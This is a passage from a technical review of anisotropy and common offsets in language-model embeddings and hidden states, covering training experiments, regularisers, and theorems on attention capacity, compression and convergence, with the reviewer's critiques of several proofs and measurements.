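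Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk multiplied the shared second moment by powers of two, which varied the table's step size by a factor of 32. As the steps grew, the partition-function score fell from 0.97 to 0.01, while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. The score alone is misleading here, because longer rows lower it by themselves. The average row length was about 22 units at the largest step size, compared with about 4 at the default, while the relative offset never exceeded 0.06. The stable loss therefore doesn't show that evenness has no effect on the loss.

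### Confined frequent tokens and early gradients

Bernas and colleagues averaged each token's row over successive training checkpoints after the warm-up phase to get a centroid, then measured how far the row strayed from it. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the mean distance correlated at about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so frequent tokens tended to stay closer to their centroids. In EuroBERT, an encoder that learns by filling in masked words, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger one. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's heavy masking and balanced mix of languages may weaken the effect.

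The centroid here is a token's own average position, so the correlation doesn't show that frequent tokens lie close to one another or that the embedding table has an offset. Adam may also contribute to the correlation by enlarging the steps of rare tokens, but Bernas and colleagues did not vary the optimiser.

They connect this confinement to unequal spread by assuming that vectors lie near a smooth surface, at least locally. If a vector lies a small distance $t$ from the centre of its neighbourhood, its displacement along the surface has size $t$, and curvature moves it off the tangent plane by an amount of order $t^2$. The gradient for a linear layer's weights is the product of the layer's input and an error signal from its output, so weights that act on the off-plane part get updates smaller by a factor of order $t$. The layer comes to rely on the tangent directions, which strengthens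 their gradients further.

This is relevant to whether training produces query and key matrices that undo an unequal spread. If directions with little variance also produce weak gradients, training would amplify them slowly.

To test the gradient part, Bernas and colleagues took hidden states from the first 30% of training in ten models and extracted the directions of largest variance. They then compared the gradient energy per dimension in these directions with the energy in an equal number of perpendicular ones. In the early phase the ratio was often above ten. It was usually lower in the last 30% of training, though not everywhere:

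| Model and place | Early ratio | Late ratio |
|---|---|---|
| EuroBERT-610M, input to the middle layer | 21.3 | 2.33 |
| EuroBERT-610M, input to the last layer | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| ModernCamemBERT, input to the first layer | 225 | 419 |

Bernas and colleagues conclude that training produces anisotropy early and then maintains it with smaller updates. Their ratios are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The weight gradient contains the layer's input as a factor, so the directions in which the input varies most will tend to have the largest gradients under almost any explanation. They also fitted the directions once, on early hidden states, and reused them for the late phase, so the late weakening could mean that the bias faded or just that the dominant directions had moved. They did not train any model with the bias removed, so the causal claim remains a hypothesis.

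### Data statistics and the input table

Particular words clump together for reasons that the softmax and the optimiser do not explain. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) traced this clumping in input tables to token statistics, in models that start from very small random weights. A row's early updates depend mostly on which target tokens tend to accompany its token. Later updates also reflect how the token combines with one or more context tokens. Tokens with similar statistics get similar updates, so their rows become similar. In an addition task, for example, the number rows first formed an ordered line, and odd numbers later separated from even ones.

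In models with attention, the attention scores scale each of these contributions, so attention is partly a cause of the clumps it later operates on. The derivation covers small initial weights, and ordinary language models may start with larger ones, although Yao and colleagues also tested their account on one real training run.

### Removing an offset that cancels on paper

A vector shared by all output rows leaves the predictions unchanged. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, removed it anyway, by subtracting the mean row from every output row after each training step. In exact arithmetic and with separate tables, this has no effect on the rest of the model. The loss is unchanged, and so is the gradient that flows back into the last hidden state:

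$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\sum_i(p_i-\delta_{it})\,e_i$$

Subtracting the mean row $\mu$ from every $e_i$ changes this sum by $\mu\sum_i(p_i-\delta_{it})$, which is zero.

Computers round numbers, however, and developers often train in bfloat16, a format with eight significant binary digits that can represent only whole numbers between 128 and 256. Stollenwerk and colleagues give an example with eleven scores, one of 128.5 and ten of 128. The top token's correct probability is 0.142, but if its score is rounded to 128, the probability drops to 0.091, the same as for the other ten. Centred scores would be close to zero, where the format can represent much smaller differences. The offset can align with the last hidden state, which makes $\mu\cdot h$ large, so rounding can erase the small differences that decide the prediction.

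They tested this on models of 16, 29, 57, 109 and 221 million parameters, with separate and with tied tables. Each run took 100,000 steps on 13.1 billion tokens of web text, at one of seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. The high rates were deliberate, because earlier work had shown that small models trained this way reproduce instabilities of large ones. They compared centring with an unmodified baseline and four other remedies:

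- weight decay
- z-loss, a penalty on the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator
- soft-capping, which squeezes every score into a fixed range
- a penalty on the squared length of the mean row

The outcome measure is learning-rate sensitivity, the average amount by which the final loss at each of seven learning rates exceeds the best loss among them. The loss of diverged runs is capped at its value before training. A lower sensitivity means that more learning rates work well.

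| 221M model | Sensitivity, separate tables | Sensitivity, tied tables |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.412 | 0.330 |
| Weight decay | 0.253 | 0.356 |
| z-loss | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Soft-capping | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| Penalty on the mean row | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| Centring | 0.061 | 0.066 |

Training was much more stable with centring than in the baseline, and somewhat more stable than with z-loss. The last three rows of the table are too close to rank, because whether a run diverges is partly chance. In baseline runs at high learning rates, the mean row and the largest score both grew very large, as the rounding explanation predicts. Soft-capping works about as well as centring even though it leaves the offset in place. This also fits the rounding explanation, in which the instability comes from the size of the scores.

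This is the cleanest causal test of a common offset so far, at least for the runs with separate tables, because centring changes nothing else in those runs. The offset cancels on paper, in that it doesn't affect what the model can compute, but a large one leaves less numerical precision for storing the differences between embeddings. Each variant's sensitivity is measured relative to its own best loss, so the result is about stability, not the quality of a well-tuned model.

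A vector shared by all keys could cause the same rounding problem in attention, but the errors are less worrying. Around a score of −10, bfloat16 values are 1/16 apart, so rounding changes the score by at most about 0.03 and the token's relative weight by about 3%. The shared vector would have to shift scores by hundreds before rounding erased differences of a whole unit. The experiments can't settle this, because Stollenwerk and colleagues normalised queries and keys in all their models, which limits the attention scores.

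### Regularisers that push for evenness

Gao and colleagues treated representation degeneration by adding the mean cosine between rows to the training loss. On a small Wikipedia corpus, this lowered a recurrent language model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 65.8 to 64.1. In translation, it raised a base Transformer's BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 27.30 to 28.38 for English to German and from 31.00 to 31.93 for German to English. A larger Transformer gained only 0.54 points.

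The mean cosine between token embeddings measures only their common offset. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, proved that under certain conditions, penalising the mean cosine is not enough to prevent degeneration. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, instead targeted the spread by pushing the singular values of the output embedding table towards a slowly decaying sequence.

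*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) studies the hidden states rather than the embedding table. It attributes the dull, repetitive text of language models to anisotropic token representations, so it trains models to spread these representations out and uses a decoding method designed for the new geometry. The combination did better than earlier methods in automatic and human evaluations on three benchmarks in two languages. Because the training and decoding changed together, this improvement is only indirect evidence that uneven hidden states caused the problem.

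Rudman and Eickhoff reached the opposite conclusion for fine-tuning. Their regulariser, I-STAR, computes one IsoScore\* from the hidden states of all layers and adds a term to the loss that rewards or penalises even spread. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase detection and question answering, with five random seeds each. Accuracy tended to fall when they rewarded evenness and rise when they penalised it. With the penalty, the average score over the five seeds was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 combinations of model and task, equal in one and lower in five.

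Most of the gains are small. The largest is about 1.2 points, on a textual inference task, and several are smaller than the variation between seeds. I-STAR also had two extra settings to tune, which gave it an advantage over the baseline. So the experiment is better evidence that these tasks don't need evenness than that unevenness improves performance on them.

Rudman and Eickhoff also applied the cosine penalty to the last layer's hidden states. The penalty shifted their mean, mostly in a single coordinate, but the IsoScore\* stayed below 0.01. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary fine-tuning in 20 of 27 cases. These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, who penalised the embedding table while training from scratch. Fine-tuning gives a model only a few passes over the data to adapt to a new geometry, and Rudman and Eickhoff caution that pretraining with I-STAR might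 give different results.

### Evenness against clusters

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, suggest why evenness might hurt classification. A linear classifier does best when all examples with the same label collapse to one point, far from the other labels. Mickus et al. derive that a high IsoScore requires large distances between all pairs, including those with the same label, so the two goals conflict.

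They tested the argument by treating the embeddings as free parameters and training them together with a linear classifier for 1,000 steps. On four tasks, the embeddings became steadily more clustered and less even. The correlation between IsoScore and the silhouette score, which measures how well the labels separate, ranged from −0.81 to −0.98. Tests on eight more tasks with three sentence encoders gave similar correlations.

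The derivation doesn't support a conflict in general, though. It drops the denominator of the cosine that defines the IsoScore, as Mickus and colleagues acknowledge, and the denominator matters. Equal, tight clumps at both ends of every axis have an IsoScore of 1 and are perfectly clustered. The number of labels decides the matter. If $K$ labels collapse to $K$ points, the centred points span at most $K-1$ directions, and the formula for the IsoScore gives

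$$\text{IsoScore}\le\frac{K-2}{d-1}$$

for $K\le d+1$. With two labels the limit is 0, and with three labels in 384 dimensions it is 0.003. With $d+1$ labels or more, it reaches 1. The conflict is thus real for sentiment or inference tasks, which have two or three labels, and this fits the results of Rudman and Eickhoff. It need not arise when a model chooses among 50,000 tokens in a few thousand dimensions.

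The argument applies only loosely to attention, which does not assign fixed labels. Tight groups of keys suit a head that treats all tokens of one kind alike, but not a head that has to pick out one token from the group.

### Which causes can reach attention

The gradient of the output table explains an offset in that table. When the input and output tables are separate, a vector shared by all output rows drops out of $\partial L/\partial h$, as shown above, so apart from rounding it can't change the layers below. The Adam explanation therefore can't account for the cone in the middle layers of Pythia, which has separate tables. The relative positions of the output rows do affect the hidden states, so the clustering of rare tokens that Gao and colleagues describe could still have an indirect influence.

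With weight tying, the drift can affect attention directly, because the drifting rows are also the vectors that enter the first layer. In a RoPE model without position vectors, a relative offset of 0.41, as in the 2.6B model trained with Adam, would give those vectors a mean cosine of about 0.17 if the rows had equal lengths. In the simplified model where attention compares the vectors directly, this would lower the effective inverse temperature by 17%. Centring a tied table also removes the offset from these input vectors, so it changes the input to attention and is no longer neutral. Stollenwerk and colleagues found similar stability gains with tied tables, but did not record how the attention weights changed.

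The gradient bias that Bernas and colleagues describe could act in every layer, including on $W_Q$ and $W_K$. They derive that attention scores should depend mostly on the tangent directions and that the softmax amplifies this dependence, but they measured gradients rather than attention scores. Rudman and Eickhoff used I-STAR to alter the hidden states in all layers and measured accuracy and geometry. Gao and colleagues tested language modelling on a recurrent network with no attention layers.

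None of these training experiments compared attention weights with and without the unevenness. The nearest evidence comes from Godey and colleagues, who injected an offset into an untrained BERT layer. That layer lacks the normalisation before attention that most current models have.

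## Theorems about a single attention layer, with and without uniform data

Theory can answer some of the questions that the training experiments leave open. Several theorems about a single attention layer assume that the vectors are uniformly distributed, but their proofs may use only part of that assumption. If a proof uses only the vectors' equal lengths, for example, the result also holds for equal-length vectors in a cone or in clumps.

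### How many attended tokens can a head tell apart?

Mudarisov and colleagues study how well one head separates the tokens it attends to from the rest. They select the $N$ tokens with the largest attention weights $\alpha_i$ and add up their weighted embeddings to get $s=\sum_i\alpha_i x_i$. A selected token is distinguishable if $\alpha_i x_i$ lies within a distance $r$ of $s$, where $r$ is small enough to exclude the weighted embeddings of all unselected tokens. $N_s$ is the number of distinguishable tokens.

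They assume that the embeddings are uniform on a sphere of radius $M$ and that no two of them are closer than $\delta$. Their Theorem 2 then bounds the expected share of distinguishable tokens from both sides:

$$1-\frac{1}{rN}\sum_{i}\xi_i\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E[N_s]}{N}\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i}\exp\Big(-\frac{(r-\xi_i)^2}{16M^2}\Big)$$

$$\xi_i^2=M^2\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_j^2+\Big(M^2-\frac{\delta^2}{2}\Big)\sum_{j\ne k}\alpha_j\alpha_k$$

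All sums run over the selected tokens, and the last one leaves out token $i$. In the proof, subtracting $\alpha_i x_i$ from $s$ leaves the sum of the other weighted embeddings, whose squared length contains the dot products $x_j\cdot x_k$. Two vectors of length $M$ that are at least $\delta$ apart have a dot product of at most $M^2-\delta^2/2$, so the distance from $\alpha_i x_i$ to $s$ is at most $\xi_i$.

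The lower bound then follows from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean at most $\xi_i$ exceeds $r$ with probability at most $\xi_i/r$. Mudarisov and colleagues use a Hoeffding-type exponential tail inequality for the upper bound.

These steps require only that the vectors have equal lengths and a minimum separation, not that they are uniformly distributed, so the lower bound holds for any arrangement on the sphere that keeps this separation. Unevenness enters only through $\xi$. For ten tokens with a weight of 0.1 each and the same cosine $c$ between every pair, the formula reduces to $\xi=M\sqrt{0.09+0.72\,c}$.

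| Ten equally weighted tokens | Spread $\xi$ | Lower bound if $r=M$ | Lower bound if $r$ is the length of $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, so nearly perpendicular | $0.30M$ | 70% | 5% |
| Mean cosine 0.5 | $0.67M$ | 33% | 10% |
| Worst case, all in one direction | $0.90M$ | 10% | 10% |

At a fixed radius, a common offset greatly weakens the guarantee. But in their experiment, Mudarisov and colleagues set $r$ to the distance from $s$ to the nearest unselected token. If the unselected tokens have tiny weights, that distance is about the length of $s$, which also grows with the offset. The guarantee is then close to zero for every arrangement, including the uniform one.

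The formula is also more pessimistic than the table suggests, because $\delta$ is the distance between the closest pair of tokens, not a typical pair. Among 1,024 uniform vectors of width 768, the largest cosine is about 0.17, which gives $\xi=0.46M$, although the actual distance for ten uniform tokens is about $0.30M$. If the embeddings are rows of the embedding table, a single repeated word makes $\delta$ zero, which violates the second assumption and pushes $\xi$ to its worst-case value.

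### A gap in the upper bound

The proof does not establish the upper bound. The tail inequality contains the mean distance between $\alpha_i x_i$ and $s$, and the proof replaces this mean with an upper bound, $\xi_i$. When $r$ is below the mean, the replacement makes the exponent more negative, so the printed bound can be smaller than the one that follows from the inequality. The inequality does not apply when $r$ is above the mean.

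Ten perpendicular vectors with equal weights are a counterexample. Each weighted vector lies $0.30M$ from $s$, so with $r=0.6M$ all ten (100%) are inside the radius, but the printed upper bound is $\exp(-0.09/16)$, or 99.4%. Uniformly distributed vectors in a high-dimensional space come very close to this arrangement, so the bound can fail even when its assumptions hold.

The numerical error in this example is small because the bound is nearly always close to 1. Neither $r$ nor $\xi_i$ can exceed $M$, so the bound never falls below $e^{-1/16}$, about 94%. Mudarisov and colleagues summarise the theorem as a limit of about 80%, but that figure can only come from their measurements.

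A correct upper bound would need to show that the distances cannot be too *small*, and the uniform assumption would help prove this. For uniform vectors the dot products average zero, so the mean squared distance is exactly $M^2\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_j^2$, and in high dimension the distances stay close to its square root. Assuming only equal lengths and a minimum separation does not give such a lower bound on the distances.

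### The 70–85% measured in GPT-2

Mudarisov and colleagues ran chapters of *War and Peace* through the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and examined all 144 heads. The share of distinguishable tokens fell as $N$ rose to about 16, then settled between 70% and 85%.

Normalising GPT-2's embeddings does not spread them evenly over the hypersphere, so using the normalised embeddings does not test the uniform assumption. Mudarisov and colleagues acknowledge that real models may violate their assumption and leave the extension to non-spherical distributions for future work.

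It is also unclear whether unevenness causes the shortfall. If the embeddings were exactly perpendicular, the squared distance to $s$ would be $|s|^2-\alpha_i^2M^2$ for a selected token and $|s|^2+\alpha_j^2M^2$ for an unselected one, so every selected token would be distinguishable. Chance cosines can change this order. If one selected token has a weight of 0.8 and another has a weight of 0.01, a chance cosine of 0.036 between them, which is typical at width 768, shifts the second token's squared distance by about $0.0006M^2$, six times its margin of $0.0001M^2$. A control with the same attention weights and random vectors would show how much of the shortfall uniform data would produce, but Mudarisov and colleagues did not run one.

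They also suggest that three heads could together cover 99% of the selected tokens, because $1-0.2^3=0.992$, but this assumes that the heads fail independently. Heads in one layer read the same hidden states, so two tokens with nearly equal hidden states are hard for all of them to separate.

Another of their results holds without any assumption about directions. With $n$ tokens in the context, every softmax weight lies between $e^{-2\Delta/T}/n$ and $e^{2\Delta/T}/n$, where $\Delta$ is the product of the query and key lengths and $T$ is the temperature, normally $\sqrt{d_k}$. These bounds are very loose. For lengths of 15 in a head of width 128, $\Delta/T$ is about 20 and the factor $e^{2\Delta/T}$ is about $2\times10^{17}$, so a single token can hold nearly all the weight in any context of practical length.

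### How many tokens a system has to store

The same ratio determines how much memory attention needs. To save memory while generating text, a system can keep only a weighted subset of the earlier keys and values and compute attention from it. In *Attention Under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, Chen and colleagues calculate how large this subset must be if the system must choose it before seeing the query. They assume values of length at most 1 and require that, for any given query, the approximate output is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least 2/3.

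Let $r_k$ and $r_q$ be upper limits on the lengths of keys and queries, and let

$$R^2=\frac{r_k\,r_q}{\sqrt d}$$

where $d$ is the width of the head. Earlier work, which Chen and colleagues summarise, had shown that the required number of tokens grows like $e^{R^2}$ in the worst case. That worst case uses evenly spread keys and a query that points exactly along one of them. For lengths of 15 and a width of 128, $R^2$ is 19.9 and $e^{R^2}$ is about 430 million tokens. A system would simply keep everything.

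Real queries do not align with any key this closely once the attention sink is set aside, as the measured cosines show. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that every cosine between a query and a key lies in an interval $[a,b]$. They assume nothing else about directions, so the keys may share an offset, vary in few directions or form clumps. The required number of tokens then grows like

$$e^{(b-a)R^2}\quad\text{if } a<0<b \text{ and } b-a\le\tfrac{1+b}{2}$$

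This is the uniform-sampling regime, where "uniform" means that the system keeps a random subset in which every token has the same chance of being included. For wider intervals, the system has to give a higher chance to tokens that could receive a lot of attention from some query, and the exponent is the smaller of $(b-a)R^2$ and $\frac{1+b}{2}R^2$.

Random sampling works because no token can have too large a share of the total weight. Before normalisation, each token's weight lies between $e^{aR^2}$ and $e^{bR^2}$, so in a context of $n$ tokens each token's share is at most $e^{(b-a)R^2}/n$. A random sample somewhat larger than $e^{(b-a)R^2}$ therefore estimates both the sum of the weights and the weighted sum of the values.

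| Cosines between queries and keys | Exponent | Size of the exponential term at $R^2=19.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | $R^2$ | 430 million |
| −0.3 to 0.3 | $0.6R^2$ | 150,000 |
| −0.27 to 0.27 | $0.54R^2$ | 46,000 |
| −0.3 to 0.1 | $0.4R^2$ | 2,800 |

Chen and colleagues estimate that most practical settings in the three models they measured have an exponent of about $0.6R^2$, which cuts the worst-case number by a factor of about 2,800. The row from −0.27 to 0.27 shows the range that uniform queries and keys would give in a head of width 128, leaving out the most extreme 0.2% of pairs. Uniform data is therefore an easy case here. The old worst case is so large because it allows a query to match a key perfectly, which almost never happens by chance in 128 dimensions.

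In the uniform-sampling regime, the exponent depends only on the width of the interval. Shifting all cosines down by 0.1 leaves the exponent unchanged as long as the interval still contains zero and stays narrow enough, much as adding a constant to all scores leaves the softmax unchanged.

The table gives only growth rates, and the guarantee requires a larger sample. The proof uses $96\,e^{(b-a)R^2}/\varepsilon^2$ tokens, which is 384 times the table's values for an error of 0.5. With an exponent of $0.6R^2$ that is 58 million tokens, so at these query and key lengths the theorem doesn't guarantee any saving for a real context. If queries and keys have length 20, $R^2$ rises to 35 and the exponential term alone exceeds a billion.

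The measured intervals are also narrower than the theorem allows. Chen and colleagues took $a$ and $b$ from the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles of the cosines, but the proof requires *every* pair to lie inside the interval. In a text of 8,192 tokens, about eight keys per query lie above such a $b$ on average, and the softmax gives these keys the largest weights. At $R^2\approx20$, a key whose cosine is 0.1 above the limit can get about seven times the largest weight that the proof permits.

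### Why the hardest case has opposed offsets

To show that no method can do much better, Chen and colleagues construct a set of keys that is as hard to compress as possible. It contains $m$ groups of identical tokens and one query for each group. For group $i$, leaving out their lengths, the key and the query are

$$k_i=\sqrt g\,u_i+\sqrt h\,e_0+\dots\qquad q_i=\sqrt g\,u_i-\sqrt h\,e_0+\dots$$

The vectors $u_i$ are nearly perpendicular, $e_0$ is a direction that all keys and queries share, and the dots stand for padding that gives each vector length one without changing any key–query dot product. A query then has cosine $g-h$ with its own key and about $-h$ with any other key.

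The offset makes the problem harder because it lets the best match lead unrelated keys by more. Without it, $h$ is zero, unrelated keys have a cosine of zero, and the lead is at most $b$. Pushing the keys and queries apart along $e_0$ lowers all cosines by $h$, so the matching part $g$ can grow to $b-a$ while the cosines stay inside the interval. With this larger lead, each query can put almost all its weight on its own group, so a summary has to keep a token from every group. The squared components of a unit vector sum to at most 1, so $g+h\le1$. Together with $g-h=b$, this gives $g\le(1+b)/2$, and this bound is the exponent for wide intervals.

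For cosines between −0.3 and 0.3, the construction has $g\approx0.6$ and $h\approx0.3$. The mean key and the mean query then have a cosine of −0.75. This is close to the values Chen and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, but not to their value for Qwen3 8B. The hard case also depends on clumping, because all tokens in a group are identical.

The resemblance does not show that real contexts are this hard to compress. Chen and colleagues leave open whether real keys have additional structure that makes them easier to compress, and why training produces opposed offsets. Their lower bound also assumes heads much wider than the logarithm of the context length, and it contains a correction factor $e^{-2\eta R^2}$ with $\eta=\sqrt{6\ln(2n)/(d-3)}$. For 128,000 tokens and a width of 128, $\eta$ is about 0.77, and the factor cancels the whole lower bound, so only the upper bound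 is informative at that size.

### How fast attention settles as the text grows

For random subsets of tokens, we can also ask how quickly attention over $n$ sampled tokens approaches attention over an unlimited supply. The error of an ordinary average shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. *Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues, 2026) shows that attention can converge much more slowly, with an error like $n^{-\gamma}$ for some $\gamma$ below ½.

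Their theorems do not assume uniform vectors. They require independent tokens whose distribution is sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with a given covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The exponent $\gamma$ depends on what they call the attention horizon,

$$H=\big\|\Sigma^{1/2}\,W_K^\top W_Q\,\Sigma^{1/2}\big\|$$

where the bars denote the largest singular value and the matrices include the usual scaling. $H$ is large when the head amplifies directions in which the tokens already vary a lot. For averages over the head's outputs, Bohbot and colleagues prove $\gamma=1/(2(1+32H^2))$ up to logarithmic factors, and the sharper $\gamma=1/(2(1+H^2))$ for Gaussian tokens.

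The slowdown comes from tokens far from the centre, which act as queries with extreme scores. The proof splits the tokens at a radius $\rho$. Inside it, the error is at most of order $e^{c\rho^2}/\sqrt n$ for some constant $c$, because sharp queries rely on few keys. Tokens outside it contribute little because their share falls exponentially in $\rho^2$. The best compromise lets $\rho^2$ grow like $\log n$, which turns $e^{c\rho^2}$ into a power of $n$, so the bound shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

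We can roughly estimate the scale for attention with identity matrices and $\beta=10$ on unit vectors of width 768 by treating the vectors as Gaussian with the same covariance.

| Spread of the vectors | $H$ | $\gamma$ | Factor in $n$ that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all 768 directions | 0.013 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Even over 20 directions | 0.5 | 0.40 | 5.7 |
| Half the variance in one direction | 5 | 0.02 | about $10^{15}$ |

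Unequal spread can therefore make a theorem based on uniform vectors far too optimistic, unless the learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ undo the stretching, in which case $H$ stays exactly the same. The main statements assume centred tokens, so they don't cover a common offset. Bohbot and colleagues note that the results extend to tokens with a non-zero mean, which then appears in the bounds.

In simulations with Gaussian tokens in four dimensions, the measured exponents agreed well with the Gaussian formula over a wide range of $H$. Bohbot and colleagues also measured exponents for tokens uniform on a sphere in 50 dimensions. Uniformity alone does not determine the rate, because $H$ also grows with the size of the learned matrices.

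The experiments on real text used BigBird, an encoder for long documents, on news and on Wikipedia articles in three languages. About 500,000 tokens stood in for an unlimited supply, and samples of 1,000 to 3,000 were drawn from them. The error shrank more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, and more slowly still in layers with a larger $H$. BERT showed the same pattern, as did BigBird when the sampling favoured nearby tokens instead of being independent.

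Using fewer keys had only a mild effect on a practical task. A BigBird model fine-tuned to sort scientific papers into 11 subjects was right 86.4% of the time with all keys and 84.5% of the time with 1,101 randomly chosen keys per query, about a quarter of the total. Doubling that number added only 0.7 points.

When a head is so sharp that each query selects a single key, convergence in the number of tokens is very slow. For one-dimensional Gaussian tokens with standard deviation $\sigma$, Bohbot and colleagues derive an average error of about $0.49\,\sigma/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Going from a thousand tokens to a million reduces this error by only 29%. They did not see the same behaviour in BigBird, and suggest that real tokens lack the symmetry between largest and smallest values that the result depends on.

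### The spectrum of the attention matrix

"Isotropic" has yet another meaning in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (Li and Yao, 2026). Li and Yao collect a head's scores in a matrix with one row and one column per token, and decompose it into singular values and singular vectors. They hypothesise that the singular vectors are randomly oriented with respect to the tokens, as if no token were special. This hypothesis concerns how a pattern is distributed over the positions in a text, not how hidden states are spread over a sphere, although Li and Yao use that picture as motivation.

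They then replace the score matrix by a diagonal matrix that contains only its singular values $s_i$. In a context of $n$ tokens, each token attends to itself with weight

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+n-1}$$

and spreads the rest evenly. The weight changes from almost nothing to almost everything around $s_i=\log n$. For 1,024 tokens, that is 6.9. A singular value of 4 gives a weight of 5%, and a value of 10 gives 96%.

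Li and Yao prove that if $k$ singular values lie well above $\log n$ and the rest lie well below, then the attention matrix has about $k+1$ singular values near 1, and the others vanish. The extra one comes from all the tokens with small $s_i$, which compute the same plain average. This holds when tokens can attend in both directions and $k$ is small compared with $n$. More of the structure remains in models that attend only backwards, where the stable rank of the attention matrix grows like $\log n$ if $k$ is fixed and the small singular values stay bounded.

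GPT-2 seems to approach this model as texts get longer. The median distance between the singular values of its real attention matrices and those of the diagonal model fell from 0.30 at 64 tokens to 0.09 at 1,024. The singular vectors of the scores also looked more randomly oriented, with a discrepancy of about 0.31 for the shortest texts and 0.10 for the longest.

Both trends are weaker evidence than they look. The longest group in the orientation test has only eight sequences, and Li and Yao caution that such discrepancies can shrink with length for purely statistical reasons. The distance between spectra weights all 1,024 singular values equally, so two spectra can be close because they agree on many small values, even if they differ in the few large ones that matter most. The large values do differ here, with a median stable rank at 1,024 tokens of 1.18 for real attention and 27.5 for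 the diagonal model.

A stable rank near 1 means that one pattern dominates the attention matrix. An attention sink would produce this, because every row would put its weight on the same token, but Li and Yao did not test whether a sink was the cause.

Going from random orientation to a diagonal matrix is an additional assumption, as they state in an appendix. Averaging the attention weights over all random orientations gives a plain average over the tokens, not the diagonal model. They also construct a score matrix whose entries all equal $2\log n/n$. It has the same singular values as a diagonal matrix whose only non-zero entry is $2\log n$. After the softmax, the constant matrix gives one non-zero singular value, while the diagonal one gives two near 1.

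A common offset produces that constant matrix when it adds the same amount to every score. The offset creates a large singular value in the scores, but the softmax removes the offset. So without the diagonal assumption, the singular values of the scores do not determine those of the attention matrix. An analyst would at least have to subtract each row's average score before decomposing the matrix.

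### Storing and retrieving patterns

Attention also works as an associative memory, which returns a stored pattern when it receives an approximate copy. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer et al., 2020) proves that, for random patterns on a sphere, the number of patterns such a memory can store grows exponentially with the dimension.

Here the uniform assumption matters only at the end of the proof. Retrieval depends on a separation condition that any set of patterns can meet, which *Hopular* (2022) restates for use with tabular data. For $N$ patterns of length $M$, the version in the capacity proof is

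$$M^2(1-\cos\theta_{\min})\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\beta N}+\frac1\beta\ln\big(2N^2\beta M^2\big)$$

where $\theta_{\min}$ is the smallest angle between two patterns. Randomness enters only in the estimate of how small that angle is likely to be. With probability $1-p$, the memory can store at least $\sqrt p\,c^{(d-1)/4}$ patterns, where $c$ is a constant above 1 that depends on $\beta$, $p$, the dimension and the length of the patterns.

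*CLOOB* (2021) gives worked values of $c$ for $p=0.001$. In 20 dimensions, with patterns of length $3\sqrt{19}$, $c$ is 3.15, which guarantees only seven patterns. In 75 dimensions, with length $\sqrt{74}$, $c$ is 1.37, which guarantees about eleven. The exponential growth makes the guarantee large only in higher dimensions. In 768 dimensions, with length $\sqrt{767}$, the formula gives roughly $10^{23}$ patterns.

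Those lengths imply very sharp attention, however. With $\beta=1$ and length $\sqrt{767}$, the inverse temperature for unit vectors is 767, whereas the query and key lengths that Chen and colleagues report correspond to about 20 to 35. At an inverse temperature of 20 in a head of width 128, the separation condition guarantees retrieval for about 140 uniform patterns. If the patterns share an offset that gives them a mean cosine of 0.5, every gap between a pattern and its competitors is half as large, and the guarantee covers only about nine patterns. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real capacity may be higher in both cases.

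Clumps are worse for the guarantee than an offset, because the condition depends on the closest pair, and two identical patterns violate it at any $\beta$. The memory can still work for every pattern without a close neighbour. The condition in *Hopular* applies to each pattern separately, so a theorem for uneven data could count the patterns that satisfy it instead of requiring all of them to.

Experiments on uneven data support the view that capacity depends on separation rather than uniformity. *Effects of Feature Correlations on Associative Memory Capacity* (2025) tested a related memory model on 50 sets of random binary patterns and 53 sets of handwritten digits. For both, capacity grew exponentially with the average separation between patterns, even though the digits are strongly correlated. The two kinds of data still differed in some respects, so average separation does not fully explain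 capacity.

*Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (2026) varied the structure of the stored patterns in a multilayer network that stores pairs of patterns. The patterns are the signs of points near a surface of dimension $D$ in a space of dimension $d$. They overlap more than random binary patterns do when $D$ is below $(2/\pi)^2d$, about 41% of $d$. Capacity remained exponential but fell as $D$ decreased. The network is not an attention layer, so the result supports only the qualitative point that concentrating patterns in fewer dimensions lowers capacity without ending its exponential growth.

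## Theorems about many layers, and tests on trained models

A language model applies dozens of attention steps, each of which moves the tokens that the next one works on. Theorems about deep models therefore have to describe how the tokens move from layer to layer. They also need an assumption about where the tokens start, which in many of them is the uniform distribution.

### Layers as time

Geshkovski and colleagues treat the $n$ tokens of a text as particles on the unit sphere. In each layer, a token adds a small multiple of its attention output to itself, and normalisation brings it back to length one. If the steps are small, the layer number behaves like a continuous time $t$, and token $x_i$ moves with velocity

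$$\dot x_i=P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j\Big),\qquad P_x\,y=y-(x\cdot y)\,x$$

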